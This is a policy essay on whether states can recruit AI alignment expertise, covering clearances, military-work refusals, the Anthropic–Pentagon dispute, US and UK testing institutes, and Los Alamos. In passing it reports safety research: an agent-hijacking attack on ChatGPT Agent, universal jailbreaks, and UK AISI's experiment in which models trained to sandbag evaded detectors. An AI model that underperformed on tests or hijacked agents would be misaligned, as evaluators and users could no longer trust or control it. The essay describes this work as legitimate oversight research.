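Frontier labs keep secrets too. OpenAI left the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, and rival labs don't normally show each other their unpublished work. A classified government project that brought several labs together could therefore be more open for its staff than the present arrangement. Researchers from different labs could compare results for the first time, provided that the project didn't put them in separate compartments. Los Alamos worked somewhat like this, because Oppenheimer got the Army to accept fairly free discussion among scientists on the site.

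Someone who leaves a lab can usually criticize it in general terms and at worst risks a lawsuit, whereas revealing classified information is a crime. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and warn the public about the industry. A cleared researcher with the same worries could take them to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but the people there might not understand the technical problem.

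Cleared staff can also see intelligence that labs can't. A lab can study its own logs, but a government might know that a foreign intelligence agency has tampered with a training dataset or placed an agent in a data center. That matters for alignment when a model starts behaving strangely, because sabotage and training mistakes need different remedies. The intelligence helps only if it reaches the people who study the model, and strict compartmentalization can block that too.

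Some methods probably should stay secret. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive them to test whether their tools would catch it, and they look for reliable ways to remove a model's safeguards. A detailed recipe for either could help an attacker. At Oak Ridge, Feynman taught the engineers how neutrons behave without teaching them how to build a bomb. An alignment team could likewise tell every group that uses a model how the model fails, but keep the method for provoking the failure secret. This requires someone with the authority to release the warning and enough technical knowledge to separate it from the rest of the finding.

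### If clearances were fast

The government is trying to shorten the clearance process. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI for very small decisions that then go up to a human. Even with faster investigations, contractors would still wait 146 days for the other two stages at current speeds.

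Agencies can also let people begin work before their vetting is complete. About 80% of the people the government vets can start before the final decision, and the preliminary check for high-risk positions takes around 24 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). However, only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter, and people allowed to start a job may still not be allowed to read Top Secret files. A president can grant temporary access to such files, as Trump did in January 2025 when he authorized interim access to top-level secrets for incoming officials for up to six months, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*.

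Delay is therefore the easiest of these obstacles to remove, at least for a small group whom the White House badly wants. Removing it would speed up the crisis hiring that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy studied and keep some of the candidates who now drop out partway through.

Even if clearances took only one day, they would still exclude every non-citizen. A president could change that rule by executive order, but this would increase the risk of espionage in a program whose secrets China would very much want. Governments can avoid the problem for some safety work by keeping it unclassified, and UK AISI already hires people of any nationality.

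Faster vetting would also leave in place the limits on publication, outside review and sharing between teams. The engineers at Oak Ridge had already passed the Army's checks when Feynman arrived, so faster checks would not have given them the information about neutrons that they lacked.

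## Do AI researchers refuse military work, and are the refusers the safety experts?

Some researchers who could get a clearance would still turn down a military project. If many do, a program run by a defense department will have even fewer people to recruit from than pay and citizenship rules already allow. If alignment researchers refuse more often than other engineers, the program will also be worse at safety than you would expect from its headcount.

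### What AI professionals say

The most detailed survey on this question is from 2020. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and got 160 replies. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense and nearly 40% felt neutral. Less than a quarter felt negative, and only 7% felt extremely negative.

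Willingness depended heavily on the project. Each respondent read about one hypothetical contract that their employer might bid for, and said whether they would work on it. One contract used machine learning to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, and 86% were willing. Another used augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, and 42% were willing. Only 19 people read about the headsets, and eight of them were willing, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two thirds. Still, the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

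If their employer bid for the contract they had read about, 36% of respondents would express interest in joining the project and 20% would avoid working on it. Resigning, or threatening to, was among the least popular options.

When asked in the survey for the most convincing reason not to do such work, 59% mentioned harm, including deaths, surveillance and a lack of safety protocols. One respondent worried about "DOD stakeholders who don't understand the potential and limits of AI". The talent gap gives people with this worry a reason to stay away, which could make it harder to recruit more experts.

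People who felt positive about defense work were more likely than those who felt negative to name clearance requirements as a drawback. Only one of the 17 people who felt negative did so (6%), presumably because this group objected to the work itself. If that pattern holds, clearance requirements and objections to the work mostly keep out different people, so the losses add up.

A 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias. CSET left national defense out of some invitations and saw no clear difference in the response, which is mildly reassuring. CSET also compared its results with a survey by the think tank RAND. In both, most respondents were comfortable working on defense projects, and their views varied with the end use. Both surveys predate the 2026 dispute described below, and neither separates alignment researchers from other engineers.

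### Project Maven and Google's second contract

The best-known refusal by tech workers came in 2018, over Google's 18-month contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

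Google dropped the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and that the number later reached about a thousand. This time the company didn't back down. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since made organizing harder by closing its internal social network and many mailing lists, and that layoffs had weakened the staff's position.

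About 4,000 people signed the 2018 letter, just under 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet now has roughly 190,000 employees, and a thousand signatures come to about 0.5%. Opinion probably changed less than that drop suggests. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff hadn't heard of the deal, because Google never clearly announced it. The share was probably also higher among AI researchers than across the whole company. According to the organizers, hundreds of AI researchers signed (Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)).

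### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already working for the military when its dispute with the Pentagon began. It won a Pentagon contract in July 2025, as did OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The Pentagon then wanted permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

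After the talks failed in late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks' collapse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

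Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results so far. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which involved a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying the ruling "completely validates" its position, and Anthropic as saying it "respectfully disagrees" and pointing to the California decision. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work but doesn't bar it from the rest of the government.

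On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The judges in the majority had no doubt that Anthropic meant well. They ruled against it because it builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the military considered authorized. Limiting what a model will do is a routine part of making it safe, so the ruling may especially worry alignment researchers. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the decision could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. It could also discourage the people who build those safeguards from working for the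 Pentagon.

Staff at rival labs took Anthropic's side. An open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. The organizers said they were unaffiliated with any AI company and had verified the signatures (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)). When the letter had just over 450 signatures, almost 400 came from Google and the rest from OpenAI, and about half of the signers gave their names (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The total later reached nearly a thousand. Separately, 37 employees of the two companies signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic (Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*). One of them was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

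Far fewer people quit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, left on 9 June after trying for months to stop Google's Pentagon deal. By August, multiple Google employees had publicly said they had resigned over the contract, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

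### Refusing weapons and refusing government

Most objections in 2026 were to particular uses of AI. Kalinowski wrote as she resigned that "AI has an important role in national security" (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal*). Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes a 25-page proposal he wrote, with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he thought Google could have offered the Pentagon. He presumably could have accepted a military contract with binding limits. The April letter at Google went further and called for the company to refuse all classified defense work.

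Civilian agencies have a better reputation among AI professionals. In the CSET survey, a majority of respondents rated NIST, now the parent agency of CAISI, favorably. Ratings of the National Security Agency leaned slightly negative, and the Department of Homeland Security did worst. An alignment researcher might therefore turn down a Pentagon project and then apply to test models at CAISI or UK AISI. The daily work could be much the same, such as checking whether a model hides something during tests. The researcher would be choosing based on how the model is used and who decides that. The government may also refuse such a researcher, as happened to Collin Burns at CAISI.

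The number of researchers who refuse also depends on whether the state builds a new program or takes over an existing one. To staff a new military program, the state has to persuade each researcher to join. If it instead takes over a lab, or buys access to its models, the researchers already work there and have to quit to refuse, possibly giving up unvested stock. Both the CSET survey and the events at Google suggest that people avoid or criticize a project much more readily than they resign. A takeover would therefore probably lose fewer objectors than a new program would fail to recruit, though some of those who stayed might work grudgingly.

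### How equal pools become unequal

The premise of the selection argument is that people who worry about AI risk are also reluctant to do military work, perhaps because they distrust concentrated power or fear that an arms race would leave no time for safety. Worried people are more common in alignment research than in capability research, so a military project would lose more alignment expertise than capability expertise.

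Suppose 80 of 100 alignment researchers are worried about AI risk, compared with 20 of 100 equally skilled capability researchers. Suppose also that 60% of the worried researchers refuse a military job, but only 15% of the others do.

| Pool | Worried people who accept | Others who accept | Total who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 alignment researchers | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| 100 capability researchers | 8 | 68 | 76 |

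The pools began equal in size, and now there are about three capability researchers for every two alignment researchers. Of the alignment researchers who accept, 65% are worried, compared with 80% of the original group. A manager who asks them whether a model is ready may get a less cautious answer than the whole field would give.

The gap between the pools matters less for a small project. The 49 alignment researchers are too few for a program that needs 60, but one that needs 20 can still find them if it looks for them specifically and the best ones haven't all refused. A program that instead hires 40 machine-learning researchers at random from everyone willing will get about 16 from alignment and 24 from capabilities.

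Salary limits have the opposite effect, because they probably keep more capability experts than alignment experts out of government. That helps a civilian testing institute, but a military project can't count on the same benefit, because some of the people who would accept less money to make AI safer don't believe the project would do that.

### Evidence for the link

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who worry about AI risk are more likely to refuse military work. The individual cases are mixed. Turner works on alignment, but Kalinowski led a hardware team and Dean helped lead the development of Gemini. All three objected to surveillance or autonomous weapons, which someone can oppose without expecting AI systems to escape human control.

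Turner's account gives some reason to doubt a strong selection effect. He wanted Dean to threaten to resign, but guesses that Dean never did. He was also disappointed that prominent AI scientists outside Google stayed publicly silent, and concluded that society can't rely on "ethics-motivated people standing firm". Dean left Google in August 2026, but nothing public shows that the Pentagon deal was the reason. If most worried researchers stay when their employer signs a military contract, a state that works through the labs would keep most of the labs' alignment expertise. But staying in a job is easier than joining a weapons program, so the same people might still refuse to join one.

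A direct test would be to ask alignment and capability researchers how worried they are about AI risk, then offer each of them hypothetical jobs at the same salary. The jobs should include building a model for the Pentagon, testing one for the Pentagon, and testing models at a civilian institute. If half of alignment researchers refuse the first job and a quarter of capability researchers do, about 60 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. At CSET's response rate, getting 60 replies would mean writing to 1,500 alignment researchers, possibly more than the frontier labs employ.

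Larger surveys of the whole field exist. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, enough to compare specialties if a future round asked about military jobs. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers' views on governing AI. Its individual answers might allow a first check on whether researchers who are concerned about safety also tend to object to military uses. Even a clear link between these opinions wouldn't show who was good at alignment work.

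The open letters allow an easier test. About half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" gave their names, so a researcher could look up their specialties and compare them with those of the labs' staff as a whole. The sample would be biased toward people who feel secure enough to sign in public, and may leave out junior staff and foreigners on work visas. A record of who resigned or asked to change teams after the Google deal would be better evidence, but only Google could compile it.

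### Who might want to join

Worry about AI risk can also draw people toward the state. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. The signers included Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). Signing a statement is much easier than taking a government job, and this one wasn't about military work. But it shows that some senior alignment researchers want the state more involved. If they came to believe a government project would end the race between companies, they would have a safety reason to join it.

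If that were the common view and the refusal rates in the example were swapped, 15% of worried researchers would refuse and 60% of the others would. The project would then have 76 willing alignment researchers and only 49 willing capability researchers. The selection argument therefore depends on what worried researchers think the project is for, and a government can partly influence that. In the CSET survey, just over 40% of respondents said they would be more willing to work with the Defense Department if it committed more strongly to safety and security, or to dealing with privacy and bias. Promises alone might not persuade researchers who saw Google drop its pledge on weapons.

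A rival country's progress could also change minds. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39% of Americans favored developing AI weapons, rising to 53% if another country was building them. AI professionals may react less than the public. In CSET's survey, 40% of those who already felt positive about defense work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with only 9% of those who felt negative. Judging by these answers, a threat would mainly increase the enthusiasm of people the Pentagon could have hired anyway. Among those who felt negative, 45% said a job without combat applications would make them more willing.

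These were answers to a hypothetical question in 2020, and a real emergency could have a much larger effect, as past wartime mobilizations have. But unless the president granted temporary access, a lab researcher who changed their mind in the first week of a crisis would still have to wait months for a clearance.

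## How much alignment expertise do governments have now?

Despite these obstacles, some alignment researchers work for governments. Their share of the field is hard to estimate because the labs don't publish how many safety researchers they employ.

The newest estimate, from March 2026, covers only the labs. A Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety. When they declined to say, Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 among the labs' more than 11,000 employees, including 119 at Anthropic.

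Glass.ai defined safety broadly, counting people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. The number who work on alignment in the narrower sense is probably smaller. But web searches miss people, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, though none of them offered a better number.

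The best figures for other employers are from September 2025, when a volunteer listed 68 active organizations and estimated that about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety. Roughly 55% worked for nonprofits and start-ups, just over 20% for universities, 15% for frontier labs and 8% for governments. Nearly all the government researchers were at UK AISI.

The volunteer estimated most of these numbers from the organizations' websites, and some are clearly wrong. The list gave one university center 10 technical researchers, but a member of the center said it had about 18. It gave Anthropic 40 people, a third of what Glass.ai found six months later, and most of that difference must come from different definitions of safety work. It also classed the US testing center as a policy organization, although the center's staff test models. The list largely omits researchers outside dedicated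 safety organizations, who now write most safety papers. An automated classification found that dedicated safety organizations or their funders backed only 150 of 954 safety papers in 2026.

Updating the older count with Glass.ai's figure for the labs and UK AISI's current staff raises the government share to about 10%. This estimate is rough because the definitions don't match, but the count of government staff would have to be several times too low for governments to employ even a third of the field.

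### The British and American institutes

UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's.

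The two budget ratios differ mainly because of a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The center also got a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer counts half of the loan, for a budget of $15 million a year, while ABC News leaves it out. Transformer's ratio of six therefore implies a British budget of $90 million, almost the same as the $80 million implied by ABC News's ratio of eight. Transformer's figure better reflects what the center can spend this year, while ABC News's is a better guide to the funding it can expect every year.

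| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Perhaps 30, if the ratio for all staff also holds for technical staff |
| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million | $10 million, plus $5 million a year from the loan |
| Leadership | An interim director appointed in September 2025; the chief technology officer also advises the prime minister | No permanent director since July 2026; the head of NIST is acting director |
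| Access to models | Priority access, through voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Published work | Regular studies, and findings in the labs' own reports | No model assessments since June 2026 |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Neither institute can compel a lab to do anything, but UK AISI has better connections within its own government. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer credits it with passing its results to regulators.

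### What happened to CAISI in 2026

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, on President Biden's instructions. When the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to Mitchell.

In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns after four days as director. Chris Fall took over later that month. He had experience managing government research, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, but his background wasn't in alignment.

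In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

That same month the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but in Transformer's account the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities, but the tests apparently had little influence.

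Later in June the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) cites reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made that decision. At the time, the government had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. According to a later report, the delay was partly meant to give the government time to finish a testing framework, which suggests that officials knew the lack of a standard was a problem.

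Fall resigned on 20 July. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* names Arvind Raman, who was already running NIST, a much larger agency, as acting director of CAISI. In August Congress started asking why CAISI's public reports had stopped.

On 4 October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of these officials is an AI researcher, so the force will depend on others for technical advice.

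By then the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

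In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross then lost his job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change who said Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer. If the October plan went ahead, the three CAISSI officials lost one of their two new bosses within weeks.

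Moving the center closer to the White House might still help. Critics fear that officials will change or bury findings the industry dislikes, but others think the center could gain influence and money. The second view deserves some weight because the center's tests had so little effect in June, when it was further away. But if its reports stay secret, outsiders won't be able to tell who is right.

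### Does the American center lack skill?

CAISI had skilled staff in July, and Transformer describes the center as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its best-known specialist is Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped develop the technique of training models on human preferences. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his government job is to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security.

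It is unclear whether he still does that job. By September 2026 he had joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. The foundation's announcement describes his work at CAISI in the present tense. But federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from matters that affect the finances of an organization whose board they sit on, so if he is still in government, he probably can't help judge OpenAI's models without a waiver. The center has also lost other people this year, but their names and number aren't public.

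Losing a senior researcher like Christiano matters more than losing a junior one. Training programs in AI safety expect more than 2,000 people to finish in 2026, so junior researchers are not scarce, but employers struggle to find senior people who can choose a research direction and supervise others. The center has a staff of perhaps 30 and may have only a handful of such people.

The center's earlier work is better evidence of its skill than its staff's résumés. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI got around those protections by combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could control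 the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

That same month CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Both results are mainly about security and misuse, so they are weaker evidence of whether the team could find a hidden goal in a model, which is closer to the core of alignment.

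More money would help with some of this. A House bill would write the center into law and raise its budget to $20 million. FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing the center would need closer to $100 million a year. He had proposed that amount in an amendment, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center would need. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more."

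A secure legal basis might make the center more attractive to researchers who saw what happened to Burns, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on a bad test result. Even the more ambitious draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan would only require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, whose recommendations they could ignore. In 2026, the American center had a small team of capable testers. Hiring ten more alignment researchers would not have fixed its shortage of money, its uncertainty about keeping a director, or its limited say in what happened to the models it tested.

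### What UK AISI has found

Some evidence of UK AISI's skill comes from system cards, the documents that labs usually publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The labs have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so the credit to UK AISI is believable. The lack of credit to CAISI is harder to interpret, because the administration had just stopped it from publishing and its findings may have stayed inside the government.

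The institute's red team does much of the work of finding such flaws. By late 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests. The institute also compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. A government that relied on the labs' claims would know that safeguards had improved, but it wouldn't know by how much, or that a determined expert could still break them in a working day.

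A second line of work measures what models can do. UK AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, match the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The gap gives anyone who wants to restrict a dangerous model an idea of how soon an unrestricted one will catch up.

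The institute's study of political persuasion, published in *Science*, was much bigger than most academic work on language models. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect than either. The team also checked more than 466,000 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The study required the researchers to train models as well as question them, although on a far smaller scale than a frontier lab.

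The best evidence about UK AISI's alignment expertise in particular is an "auditing game" it published in December 2025. Unlike the studies above, it addressed whether a model was hiding something from its developers. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could have. This is called sandbagging, and it could lead an evaluator to underestimate a dangerous model. A second team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

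The second team couldn't reliably identify the sandbagging models. Reading the models' answers failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Tools that examine a model's internal activity looked more promising, but the first team had trained some models to behave in ways that interfered with these tools. Further training worked best. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models performed at full strength. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

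The experiment is evidence of skill even though the detection effort failed, because few groups could have assembled both a team capable of building a convincing fake and another that knew the best available detection methods. The result is also a practical warning to every government that relies on test scores. However, researchers had trained these models to sandbag, so it is uncertain how well the lessons carry over to a model that learned to do it without anyone intending it.

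### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The office employs more than 100 people, but many are lawyers, policy officers and managers of research funding. The September 2025 count put about 50 of its staff under AI governance and none under technical safety research. That count surely misses a few technical people, but the balance is probably right.

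Recruitment has been slow. The Commission generally hires only citizens of member states, which rules out most British and American researchers, and the post of lead scientific adviser stayed vacant for much of 2025. The office can hire outside contractors to test models, but it would still need enough staff of its own to notice when a contractor or a lab's lawyers got something wrong. Brussels, like Washington, therefore has less technical talent than the labs, and the gap may do more damage in Brussels because the office's judgments have legal force.

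In China, as in the United States, the state seems to be behind companies in capability expertise, since the most capable Chinese models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its position in alignment expertise is less clear. State-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory train large models and also publish safety research. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, released a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Chinese companies have on the whole published less about the safety of their models than Western frontier labs. If publications are a fair guide, the Chinese state may have as much alignment expertise as the companies do, or more.

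Published work may not be a fair guide, since companies can do safety work without publishing it. Staff counts are also inconclusive. The September 2025 list includes one group of about ten technical safety researchers at Peking University and roughly 35 policy staff at four Chinese organizations, but one researcher pointed out that it omits Chinese groups that describe themselves as working on AI safety. China's official counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and laboratories, so its own headcount is a poor measure of the expertise it can draw on.

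Even less is known about the Chinese military. It buys much of its AI from companies and universities, and Chinese military writers have complained for years about a shortage of technically trained officers. No public source shows how many people it has working on alignment, if any. But a Chinese program would have one advantage over an American one, because a citizens-only rule would probably exclude few of the leading AI researchers working in China.

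### From testing a model to building one

UK AISI is good evidence that a state can assemble a team of skilled testers within about three years, but weaker evidence that a state could build an aligned model. A tester is useful if they find one serious flaw, while a developer has to find its cause, change the training without creating new flaws, and decide whether the risk from undiscovered flaws is tolerable. UK AISI's jailbreakers have beaten every safeguard they have faced, but designing one they couldn't beat is harder, and the labs haven't managed it either.

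Testers also have less practice training models. People learn what tends to go wrong in a large training run by doing many of them, and UK AISI can't afford even one. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, which is more than the institute's yearly budget. Its researchers have trained smaller models for their experiments. Some also trained models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind before they joined, though that knowledge goes out of date.

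The team's skills would transfer best if the state took over an existing project. In the auditing game, the most effective method required training the suspect model further, which outside testers can do only if the lab lets them. A government that controlled the weights could let its testers do this and question the people who trained the model. The testers could then probably judge the model better than they can now, but fixing it would still depend on the lab's staff.

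The main example so far is discouraging for a state that wants to build its own model. The United States has the world's leading labs, and its government has employed one of the best-known alignment researchers, but it gave his center $10 million a year and let other officials make the decisions. A larger program would have more money and more attention from the president, but it might also face more of the political interference that led to CAISI losing a director in four days.

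## Could a state obtain the expertise in other ways?

A state that wants to build or take over a frontier model could obtain the expertise without recruiting experts one at a time on civil-service pay. In an emergency, it could call scientists away from other work, as the United States did in the Second World War. It could also take control of a company that already employs the experts, or have AI systems do the alignment research.

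### How Los Alamos found its physicists

The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for mobilizing scientists, but its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos recruited slowly at first. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer reported in January 1943 that only one of the men he had approached, the physicist Robert Bacher, had agreed to come. Most candidates already had important work, and recruiters could tell only the scientists what the job involved (Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*).

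The Army wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory, but many scientists objected to becoming officers. Bacher and Isidor Rabi, who both worked on radar at MIT, thought a military environment was bad for research. OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*, a US Energy Department history, describes the letter that resolved the dispute. The letter told recruits that the work had the president's authority and promised that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. The staff would become commissioned officers only when large and dangerous experiments began, in 1944 at the earliest (*"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*). Bacher accepted but promised to resign if the Army took over, which it never did. Rabi stayed at MIT and became a consultant.

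Oppenheimer spent three months crossing the country to recruit, and by spring scientists were arriving from a dozen institutions. Many were émigrés. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, came from Germany, Edward Teller and John von Neumann from Hungary, and Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè from Italy. Segrè, who later noticed the danger at Oak Ridge, was still an Italian citizen when he joined, so today's rules would deny him a Top Secret clearance. Vetting was slow then too, and from September 1943 the laboratory supplemented it by letting members vouch for one another's loyalty.

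This openness let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team and passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. But a citizens-only rule would not have kept out every spy, because Theodore Hall, who also passed designs to the Soviets, was born in New York.

Los Alamos paid many of its younger scientists on a wartime scale based on their degrees and experience. It paid others at their previous rate, on a principle of "no loss, no gain". Professors' salaries normally covered ten months' work, so they received a fifth more for working all twelve. Salaries above $400 a month, or about $90,000 a year in today's money, were practically frozen. The pay was modest, but professors didn't have to take a cut to join. By contrast, an AI lab researcher today with the $1 million package assumed earlier would lose about 80% of it in a US government job at the General Schedule cap.

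### Which of those conditions hold for AI?

The scientists who went to Los Alamos did so during a war, and many of the émigrés among them had fled the Nazi government, which they feared would build the bomb first. No private employer offered better-paid work on the same problem. Most of the technical staff were also young enough to be drafted, and the laboratory could request deferments for them. When the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 in 1944, the Army drafted the laboratory's youngest specialists and then returned them to their old jobs in uniform.

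Few of these conditions hold for AI in 2026. Some researchers fear that China will get ahead, but the United States isn't fighting a comparable war and has no draft. Private labs pay several times what the government does and offer the best models and the most experienced colleagues.

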